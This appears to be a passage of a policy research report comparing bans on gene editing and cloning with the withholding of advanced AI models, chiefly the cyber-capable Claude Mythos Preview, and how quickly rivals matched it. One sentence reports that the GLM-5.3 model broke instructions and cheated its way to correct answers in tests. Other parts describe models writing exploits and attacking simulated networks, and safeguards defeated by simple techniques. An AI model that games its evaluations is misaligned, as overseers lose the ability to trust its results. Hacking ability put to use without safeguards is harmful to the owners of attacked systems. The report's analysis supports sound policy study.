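Heritable genome editing changes the genes of an embryo, sperm or egg so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. CRISPR, a tool that made gene editing much easier, appeared in 2012, and by 2015 scientists were publishing appeals not to use it for heritable editing. *Trust in Science* compares these appeals to those of 1974, since both began with informal talks and led to a published letter and then a conference. Chinese guidelines had forbidden heritable editing since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty.

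Less than four years after the appeals began, a researcher in Shenzhen ignored them. On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a crime (BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*). A Russian scientist, Denis Rebrikov, said he intended to be next, but the Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and no birth is known to have followed.

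Most governments that have considered the question forbid the birth of gene-edited babies. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a survey published before the most recent laws, found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited such births, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed them. A European convention bans them in 29 countries, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). The United States has no explicit federal ban on the research, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is not allowed to consider applications for clinical trials (ISCT, *The likely future of heritable human genome editing*, 2025). Japan's parliament passed a law against gene-edited babies on 17 July 2026 (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026).

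Commercial interest has grown as well. Three scientific and industry societies called for a ten-year international moratorium in May 2025, and repeated the call that November in response to companies' efforts to normalize the practice (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)). Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes and thinks it may be time to reconsider the ban. The method can improve while the ban on its use holds, because scientists continue to edit embryos in the laboratory, which only 23 of the 96 countries in the survey prohibited.

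Reproductive cloning means producing a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. It became a serious prospect in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. A European treaty against it opened for signature in 1998, Britain outlawed it in 2001, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005. Congress never passed a specific ban, though the FDA claimed authority over any attempt and several states passed their own laws.

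In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned baby but never provided proof. Nobody has substantiated a claim to have cloned a human in the almost thirty years since Dolly the sheep. Scientists continued to clone animals, and in 2018 a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method.

### Was the work delayed, moved or abandoned?

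| Case | Delayed | Moved elsewhere | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months, up to two years for some work | A little, under the later rules | None known |
| H5N1 | A year, more for groups with US funding | None known | None known |
| US funding pause | More than three years for some projects | Possible, since it bound only US funding | Probably some |
| Heritable editing | Eight years so far for a second team | First births came from a scientist outside the consensus | Not by companies |
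| Human cloning | Almost 30 years so far | Unproven private claims | Largely |

The delays in the table are upper limits, because nobody knows when the work would otherwise have succeeded. Human cloning might have taken decades even without a ban. How quickly researchers catch up after a pause is also disputed.

The length of the temporary pauses depended heavily on how long officials took to write rules. The H5N1 researchers planned to pause for 60 days but waited six times as long, partly so that governments could review their policies. The 2014 funding pause ended when a review procedure was ready, and the projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold until guidance is issued. What has to happen before a pause can end is probably a better guide to its length than the announced date.

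Work that moves elsewhere is harder to detect. The Harvard team's trip to Britain is well documented because the scientists had no reason to hide it. A foreign laboratory that starts work on a subject after an American pause may have planned to do so anyway.

Abandoned work leaves even less evidence. Reviewers saw only four projects under the 2017 procedure. Scientists may have stopped proposing such experiments, or officials may have interpreted the rules narrowly and sent few projects for review, as the critics' complaint would suggest. The two projects from 2013 show that at least some scientists returned to this work after several years.

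### Why did some bans hold?

A pause is easier to agree on when only a few groups can do the work, but a short pause doesn't require this. The small number of groups helps to explain the H5N1 pause, since the 40 researchers included the leaders of both groups that had done the disputed experiments. But in 1974 recombinant DNA methods were already spreading to many laboratories, and those laboratories stopped too. By 2018 many teams could have edited an embryo, and one was enough to break the consensus.

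Weak demand seems to explain the long bans better. According to the 2025 ISCT article on heritable editing, there is no good use for it and little money in it. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can instead have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Few people want a cloned child either. Recombinant DNA, by contrast, promised new medicines and profits, and its full pause lasted seven months. The 2014 funding pause is an exception. Scientists wanted to do the research but had to wait three years because they couldn't easily replace their main funder.

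An edited or cloned baby looks like any other, so a violation of either ban could go unnoticed. The world learned about the edited twins largely because the scientist responsible wanted recognition, while Clonaid could claim to have cloned a baby without letting anyone check. The record of compliance with both bans therefore depends partly on the assumption that anyone who succeeded would want credit. Funders can more easily see virus experiments, which appear in grant applications and papers, but officials must still decide whether each one falls under the ban.

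Professional penalties probably mattered in the 1970s, when biologists depended on NIH grants and their colleagues' good opinion. Such penalties did not deter He Jiankui, who seems to have expected praise. He lost his university post and went to prison, and no one is known to have repeated his experiment. But because prison is a legal penalty, it is unclear whether professional disgrace alone would have deterred others.

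Scientists observed the voluntary pauses of 1974 and 2012 without any law requiring them to, so a short halt does not need legal force. Legal force may matter more for how long a ban lasts, because both voluntary pauses were meant to be temporary, whereas a law stays in force until a government changes it. Yet the United States has gone almost thirty years without human cloning despite having no specific federal ban, though anyone attempting it would have faced FDA regulation.

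The bans on edited and cloned babies have legal force, but there is also little demand for either practice, and both carry serious risks for the child. Most attempts to clone animals fail, and many cloned animals that are born have health problems. A careful doctor might have refused to try either practice even if it were legal, so these two cases can't show how much the law achieved. Embryo editing may become a better test of the law's effect if companies make it safer and find paying customers while the bans remain.

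## How quickly do others reproduce leading AI systems?

A moratorium asks everyone to stop, but when an AI company keeps a new model to itself, its rivals can continue, and they are often already building something similar. In the five cases below, outsiders had a comparable system in four to seven months, though the public waited almost two years for an equivalent of GPT-3.

| System | Announced | Not public at the time | Who reproduced it | Time taken | How close |
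|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text) | February 2019 | Full-size weights, training data | Brown University students | 6 months | Same size, broadly successful |
| GPT-3 (text) | May 2020 | Weights, training code | DeepMind; later Meta | 7 months; 23 months | Better; about equal |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein shapes) | Late 2020 | Weights, code, most of the method | A small academic team | 7 months | 80 against 90 on a measure of accuracy |
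| AlphaFold 3 (proteins with other molecules) | May 2024 | Weights, code | Chai Discovery; later MIT | 4 months; 6 months | Similar |
| o1 (reasoning) | September 2024 | Weights, training method | DeepSeek | 4 months | Equal or somewhat worse, depending on the tests |

### From GPT-2 to o1

GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, was an early test of withholding a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical description and the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million weights. The largest had 1.5 billion. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI feared misuse of the larger versions and wanted to learn from the small ones first. OpenAI also withheld the training data and the code for assembling them (Brown University, *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, 2023).

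Two of those students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built a substitute for the data and trained a full-size model, which they released that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's policy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, counts their replication as a success. In *Addendum*, however, the maker of another 1.5-billion-weight copy reports that the copy was identical to GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse.

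More groups could build a model like GPT-2 than public releases suggested. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and some other developers were also withholding models. When OpenAI released the full version in November, nine months after announcing it, other developers had already released larger models.

GPT-3 took longer to copy. OpenAI described it in a detailed paper in May 2020 and soon let customers use it, but did not release the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, though it did not announce Gopher for another year. Meta released the first open equivalent, OPT-175B, to approved researchers in May 2022. It counts as a replication because its scores on the same tests were within 2 per cent of GPT-3's, although some users found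 it noticeably worse at practical tasks.

Meta's project took only an estimated 78 days, so most of the 23 months had apparently passed before it began. As with Damascus steel, the delay was much longer than the time anyone spent on the work. Rethink Priorities blames the delay mainly on the price of computing power, which had fallen sharply by 2022, and to a lesser extent on a shortage of people who had trained such large models. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that also tried to copy GPT-3, produced only a much smaller model. By one rough estimate, having OpenAI's training code would have saved EleutherAI two months but Meta only two weeks.

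In late 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and outsiders learned how well it worked and roughly how it was designed. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an academic team used this information to build RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2 with perhaps half the computing power. Both groups published their papers on the same day in July 2021, so the academics had worked without the details in DeepMind's paper.

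DeepMind published the method behind AlphaFold 3 but not the code, and let biologists make a limited number of predictions on a website. Chai Discovery, a startup, released a program of similar accuracy in September 2024. A team at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, about a week after DeepMind released its own code.

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview on 12 September 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI published test scores and said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It gave few details of the training and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

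The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, 130 days after the o1 preview came out. On the index that Raschka uses, R1 matched the o1 preview at release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses different tests, on which R1 scored 12 points lower. A revised R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview, so the return time is about twice as long on these tests.

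Some rivals may have been far quicker in private. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement, but Anthropic didn't release its first public reasoning model until February 2025.

### How the open-weight lag is calculated

Developers now release models so often that researchers usually track a running lag instead of dating each reproduction. Raschka measured the lag of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release by finding the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which put its lag at 64 days.

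The lag had reached 93 days by 3 December only because Kimi was still the best open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better one appears, so it is shortest on release day. If the next advance came 100 days after Kimi's release, the lag would average 114 days over that period.

Other leading open-weight models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1, in 2024) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo, in December 2026) behind at release. Ergo is the best American open-weight model, so users who can't or won't use a Chinese model face a lag about three months longer than those who do.

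The calculation also includes only those closed-model scores that open-weight models have already reached. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of how long others take to match leading AI systems range from two to ten months. Two government bodies measured this lag by testing GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported its results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI names the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembles, and the lag in the table is calculated from their release dates.

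| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, since 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Coding, research and office tasks | 5 to 6 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
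| An analysis of 17 tests | 2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 |
| The same analysis | 2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Computer security, GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | October 2026 | Computer security, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from the rule for what counts as catching up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the results. It treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. A model that is probably slightly worse can therefore count as equal. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to score higher outright, its estimate for 2026 would rise from four months to six, which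 is close to CAISI's figure.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew. Epoch AI gave a range of 1.1 to 5.3 months for the first estimate, and it changed its method for the second. The first estimate averaged the time that open-weight models took to reach each score, while the second averaged the lag over days, which includes the waits between releases.

Whether a test's questions are public makes a larger difference to the measured lag. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data. In the analysis of 17 tests, the lag was almost twice as long when the questions were private. CAISI's results show the same pattern. On a well-known public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent. On CAISI's unpublished test, which involves rewriting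 a program in another language, they scored 42 and 78 per cent.

That contrast arises partly because most leading models now do well on the public test, which leaves little room for them to differ. The 17-test analysis may also slightly overstate the lag on private tests, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use outside hosts, some of which run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Private tests are still the better guide to unfamiliar work, where the lag is probably longer than the three or four months that people usually quote.

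In computer security, how far GLM-5.2 lags behind other models seems to depend on the length of the task. On AISI's 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

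AISI found a shorter lag than in 2025, but warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate of a longer lag might mean that open-weight models were having difficulty matching those jumps, but the difference might equally come from different tests.

Researchers also disagree about the trend, and there is no clear one in either direction. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and time how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. They conclude that the time halves with each era, most recently from 8.5 months for o1 to 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. But three eras are few data points for a trend, and GPT-5.2, which came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests,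 took six months to match. The analysis of 17 tests found instead that the gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* compares two general indexes and gets noticeably different curves from them.

The lag of Chinese models is a separate measure from the open-weight lag, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. Epoch AI puts the Chinese lag at 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The open-weight lag was shorter for most of that period, when Meta's models often led the open-weight field.

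### What lets followers catch up

Followers learn a great deal from what the leaders publish. By the time Meta copied GPT-3, most of the ideas behind it were in papers, and free software for training very large models was available. Replications also produce resources that others can use. The text collection that the Brown students assembled to copy GPT-2 was still downloaded almost 500,000 times a month in 2023.

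Knowing that a system works can help imitators even more than knowing how to build it. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up its imitators. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but had not realised how useful such a model would be. DeepMind had been paying more attention to large language models than Google had, and it overtook GPT-3 in seven months, while Google took about 18. Hiroshima similarly showed other governments that atomic bombs worked, but they still had to build factories, whereas Google already had the equipment.

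Knowledge spreads between companies when people change jobs and when researchers gossip. Nobody has measured how much time this saves followers. Epoch AI doubts that it favours them much, since people and ideas also move towards the leading companies. Even a follower that learned a complete method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the Chinese developers, use more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so followers evidently don't learn complete methods.

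Distillation lets followers train their models on a leading model's answers, which papers don't provide. It can work with little data, as DeepSeek showed by training smaller models on about 800,000 answers from R1. One of these, with slightly fewer active weights than R1, scored 62 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 72 for R1. Much smaller models lose far more of R1's ability, and the smallest scored only 34.

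Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which may amount to 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for its small models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

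Analysts disagree about how much distillation helps followers catch up. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a follower get close to the leaders with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it with more practice problems and more computing power. A company can't distil the practice problems or the systems needed to run them. This argument relies partly on Z.ai's own account, and Interconnects accepts that Chinese companies could be extracting the hidden reasoning of American models on a large scale. The two views are compatible if distillation supplies a good starting point and reinforcement learning produces the remaining improvement.

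Computing power probably limits how quickly others can reproduce leading AI systems. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI thinks that no combination of copying and distillation fully makes up for a difference that large, and suspects that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the difference in computing power has too. American chip export controls could widen that difference.

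The most important of these causes depends on what the follower lacks. DeepMind only needed to be convinced that GPT-3's approach was worth the money. EleutherAI was convinced from the start but lacked the computing power and experience.

### A lag is not a rediscovery time

The lag starts when a company releases a model, which may be long after it first had the capability. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 had finished training 218 days before its release. If a company tests a new model for four months and an open-weight model matches it two months after release, the lag is two months but the return time is six. Interconnects calls this delay before release the largest reason Chinese models look so close to American ones. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, and can keep improving it while American companies are still testing theirs.

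The measured lag is also too short if the follower matches the leader's test score but is less useful. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. According to Interconnects, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 will probably be good at a narrower range of tasks than its American rivals. Z.ai's main models have not been able to handle images.

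The lag ends when anyone can download an equally good model, which is too late for some purposes because a rival company may have had one for months. For GPT-3, the gap between the rival's model (Gopher) and the downloadable one (OPT-175B) was 16 months. The earlier date matters to a company that wants to know how long its lead will last, but the later date matters more for misuse, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

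The most important limit is that the followers had help. They could read about the leader's product, pay to use it, compare their own results with its scores and train on its answers. In the terms used for older technologies, this is closer to reconstruction than to rediscovery. A lag of three or four months therefore does not mean that a rival would have caught up as quickly if the leader had kept everything secret.

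Evidence on unaided rediscovery is scarce. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had not published its work on GPT-3, or an earlier paper showing that larger models improve predictably, another developer would have made one of these discoveries within about six months, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement about something that did not happen, and it concerns the first rival to succeed, not the wider public. In a real case with limited help, academics knew AlphaFold 2's results but only the outline of its method, and they got most of the way to matching it in seven months.

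Both cases come from fields in which several strong groups were already doing similar work. This was also true of o1. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models use more computation before answering, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so some of them might have built a reasoning model soon afterwards even if OpenAI had said nothing. Complete secrecy would delay rivals like these only slightly, but it would delay a follower that depends on distillation for longer, because the follower would have no answers to train on.

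## What happened after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. It gave access only to selected organisations, more than 40 according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Eleven, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined Project Glasswing, an effort to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

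Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months.

Anthropic kept the weights and most of the model's answers private, but it published test results and described how it had searched for flaws, so rivals knew at once what a model could do. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working unaided. If so, any company improving its models in those ways was already moving toward the same ability.

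### How far ahead was it?

Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits, which an attacker has to do after finding a flaw. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests, most of them on exploitation, into one index. Leading models had improved along a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, which means a model this capable would have been expected in about November 2026. The 90 per cent range for the lead is 3 to 13 months. Four tests account for much of the jump, and one of them is Anthropic's own. On the same index, OpenAI's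 GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

### Closed rivals caught up by June

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. It solved 71.4 per cent of the hardest short tasks set by Britain's AISI, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some sceptics took such results as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated.

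Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview had two versions, and that GPT-5.5 was close to the early one. The organisations in Project Glasswing had a stronger version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this stronger version beat GPT-5.5 when AISI tested it in May. It was also the first model to complete the harder of AISI's two simulated networks.

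A closed model from OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview, at least on some tests, within 77 days, less than half of Graham's shortest estimate. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Mythos 5 had come out two weeks earlier and was modestly better than Mythos Preview. Graham's estimate was doubtful from the start, because the Axios article that carried it also reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model.

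Meanwhile, Anthropic had relaxed its own restriction in early June by releasing Fable 5, a public version with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. It suspended Fable 5 on 12 June under a US government order and began restoring access on 1 July. Anthropic still had the weights, so it didn't have to rebuild the model. The order did little to slow the field, because OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive while Fable 5 was unavailable.

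Closed rival models did not give everyone these abilities. OpenAI had planned to limit its similar model to selected companies, and the public versions of the leading American models had safeguards. Anthropic's restriction was always likely to keep these abilities from the general public for longer than from OpenAI.

### Did an open-weight model match it?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two government institutes tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models scored 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models ran an attacker's own code on the target,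 the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network allows a direct comparison with Mythos Preview. The earlier figures below come from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) and from AISI's retest in May.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
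|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed, February) | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | Not given | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June) | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July) | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models by July | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was about as good at this attack as Opus 4.6, which was then five months old, and clearly worse than either version of Mythos Preview. The simulated network has no defenders, and the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get from the models.

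The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Fable 5 had been available for less than four weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out.

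A month later, another Chinese company showed that the skill could be acquired without distillation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, after training it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to Baptista and Chen, the company also presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's approach, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too.

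Anthropic thought other models had largely caught up with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which it published on 29 September, says that similarly capable models "have now arrived". It also reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests and never defeated those on Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in making an unguarded rival look dangerous, though less obvious reason to exaggerate how close that rival has come to its own model. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the exploit test result as near-parity.

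Other tests put GLM-5.3 further back. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Mythos Preview had completed 29 per cent of its runs on a similar set of Irregular's scenarios. If the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3 completed at most 23 per cent, because it never succeeded at the other ten. Barry puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from August, that makes it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. There is also some reason to doubt its higher scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it broke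 instructions and cheated in separate tests.

GLM-5.3 can probably do the kind of work that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, but less reliably. If that counts as a match, anyone could download a matching model after about 143 days, roughly a month before the start of Graham's range. If a match has to be as good on most tests, GLM-5.3 did not qualify, and the forecast for open-weight models could still prove right. Kimi K3.1 Pro has led open-weight models in general ability since November, but Kimi K3's results show that a model can have a high general score and still be much weaker at hacking.

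### Could small models already do the same?

AISLE, a security company, argued within two days of the announcement that much of what Anthropic was withholding was already widely available. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes extracting the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and giving it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system built around a model, not in the model. AISLE builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

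The eight models did not have to find the relevant code, which is a large part of the work in a program that may have hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledges this and does not claim that the models could have found and exploited the flaw on their own. The models also differed widely on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One gave essentially the full explanation, while another said the code was sound.

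A reader then noticed that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after developers had repaired it. Fort tested six models on the repaired code, three times each. Only one was right every time, and three were wrong every time. A model that called all code unsafe would also have detected the original flaw, so the eight successes are weak evidence that such models would be useful. Somebody has to spend time checking each false alarm.

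Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tried a harder version on 17 April. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models, including three leading closed ones, the whole file containing each of two showcased flaws, and ran each model eight times per flaw. None of the 80 runs gave a fully correct answer, and only three named the right part of the file as their main finding. But when Semgrep supplied only the right part, all three closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run.

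But Semgrep's test also differed from Anthropic's search. It used a single plain request, whereas Carlini and colleagues let Mythos Preview run the software and check its own guesses. They ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD alone, for just under $20,000. An older model with the same tools and budget might have found some of the same flaws, but neither company tested this.

Later evidence supports AISLE's claims about finding flaws more than its claims about exploiting them. Epoch AI thinks models were already very good at finding flaws before April. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and their leader saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools. In June the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a Semgrep test of one narrow type of flaw, while two set-ups using Claude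 scored 37 and 28 per cent, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*.

None of the models Fort tested, however, reproduced the most inventive step in Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit, though several proposed alternatives that Fort did not try. Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench three months later are stronger evidence that open-weight models still lacked the exploitation part of Mythos Preview's capability.

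### What the delay was worth

The size of the gain depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it had published the weights, attackers would have had the model almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights became available. A public release with safeguards is a more realistic alternative, and the restriction delayed that by only two months, until Fable 5 was released. Anthropic used some of that time to develop the safeguards, which it had said in April it needed before releasing such a model widely.

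AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and Anthropic's partners used it. Fasano and colleagues say the partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations published 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. Mozilla made about 14 months' worth of security fixes to Firefox in 30 days, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Some of this increase came from the large amount of searching Anthropic paid for, and older models might have found many of the same flaws.

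Finding a flaw protects users only once they have the fix. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws it had found. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a median wait of 19 days between writing a fix and releasing it for Firefox, a favourable case because it updates itself. Business software typically takes many weeks or months. Anthropic's rules let a flaw stay private for up to 135 days after Anthropic reports it. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that period ended on 20 August, about a week before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. The five months between the announcement and that release were therefore enough for well-run projects but short for slower ones. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and found no confirmed fix for most entries.

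Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the restriction prevented a disaster. In early October, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious flaw disclosures that people called "Black October" followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by the argument but is more nervous about it. The disclosures are weak evidence either way, since defenders may have found many of the flaws first. The month after GLM-5.3's release is also a poor guide to what would have happened in April, because defenders had already spent almost five months repairing software with Mythos Preview's help when GLM-5.3 arrived.

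## Does deleting a trained AI model remove the capability?

Anthropic could bring back Fable 5 within weeks of suspending it because it still had the weights. Deleting the weights is more drastic, and American regulators have required several companies to do it. A company that deletes every copy of a model can't run it again, but it can usually train another model that does the same things, and the cost of training one falls every year.

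### What survives deletion

A company that trained a large model probably has several copies of the weights. Engineers save them at intervals during training, so that a crash doesn't ruin the run, and keep backups of the finished model. Cloud providers that run the model for customers may also have copies. One overlooked copy of the finished weights is enough to restore the model, and even a copy saved halfway through training would avoid much of the work of retraining it.

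Even if the company finds and deletes every copy, it still has the training data, the code and the records of its experiments, including the ones that failed. Its staff will remember much of this even if the company deletes the records too. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers' private techniques changed the computing power needed to reach a given capability by a factor of up to 61. The original team might be able to rebuild a model with far less computing power than an outsider would need.

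Models distilled from the deleted one also remain, often at other companies. They have only part of its ability, but the answers its customers saved could help train a better distilled model later.

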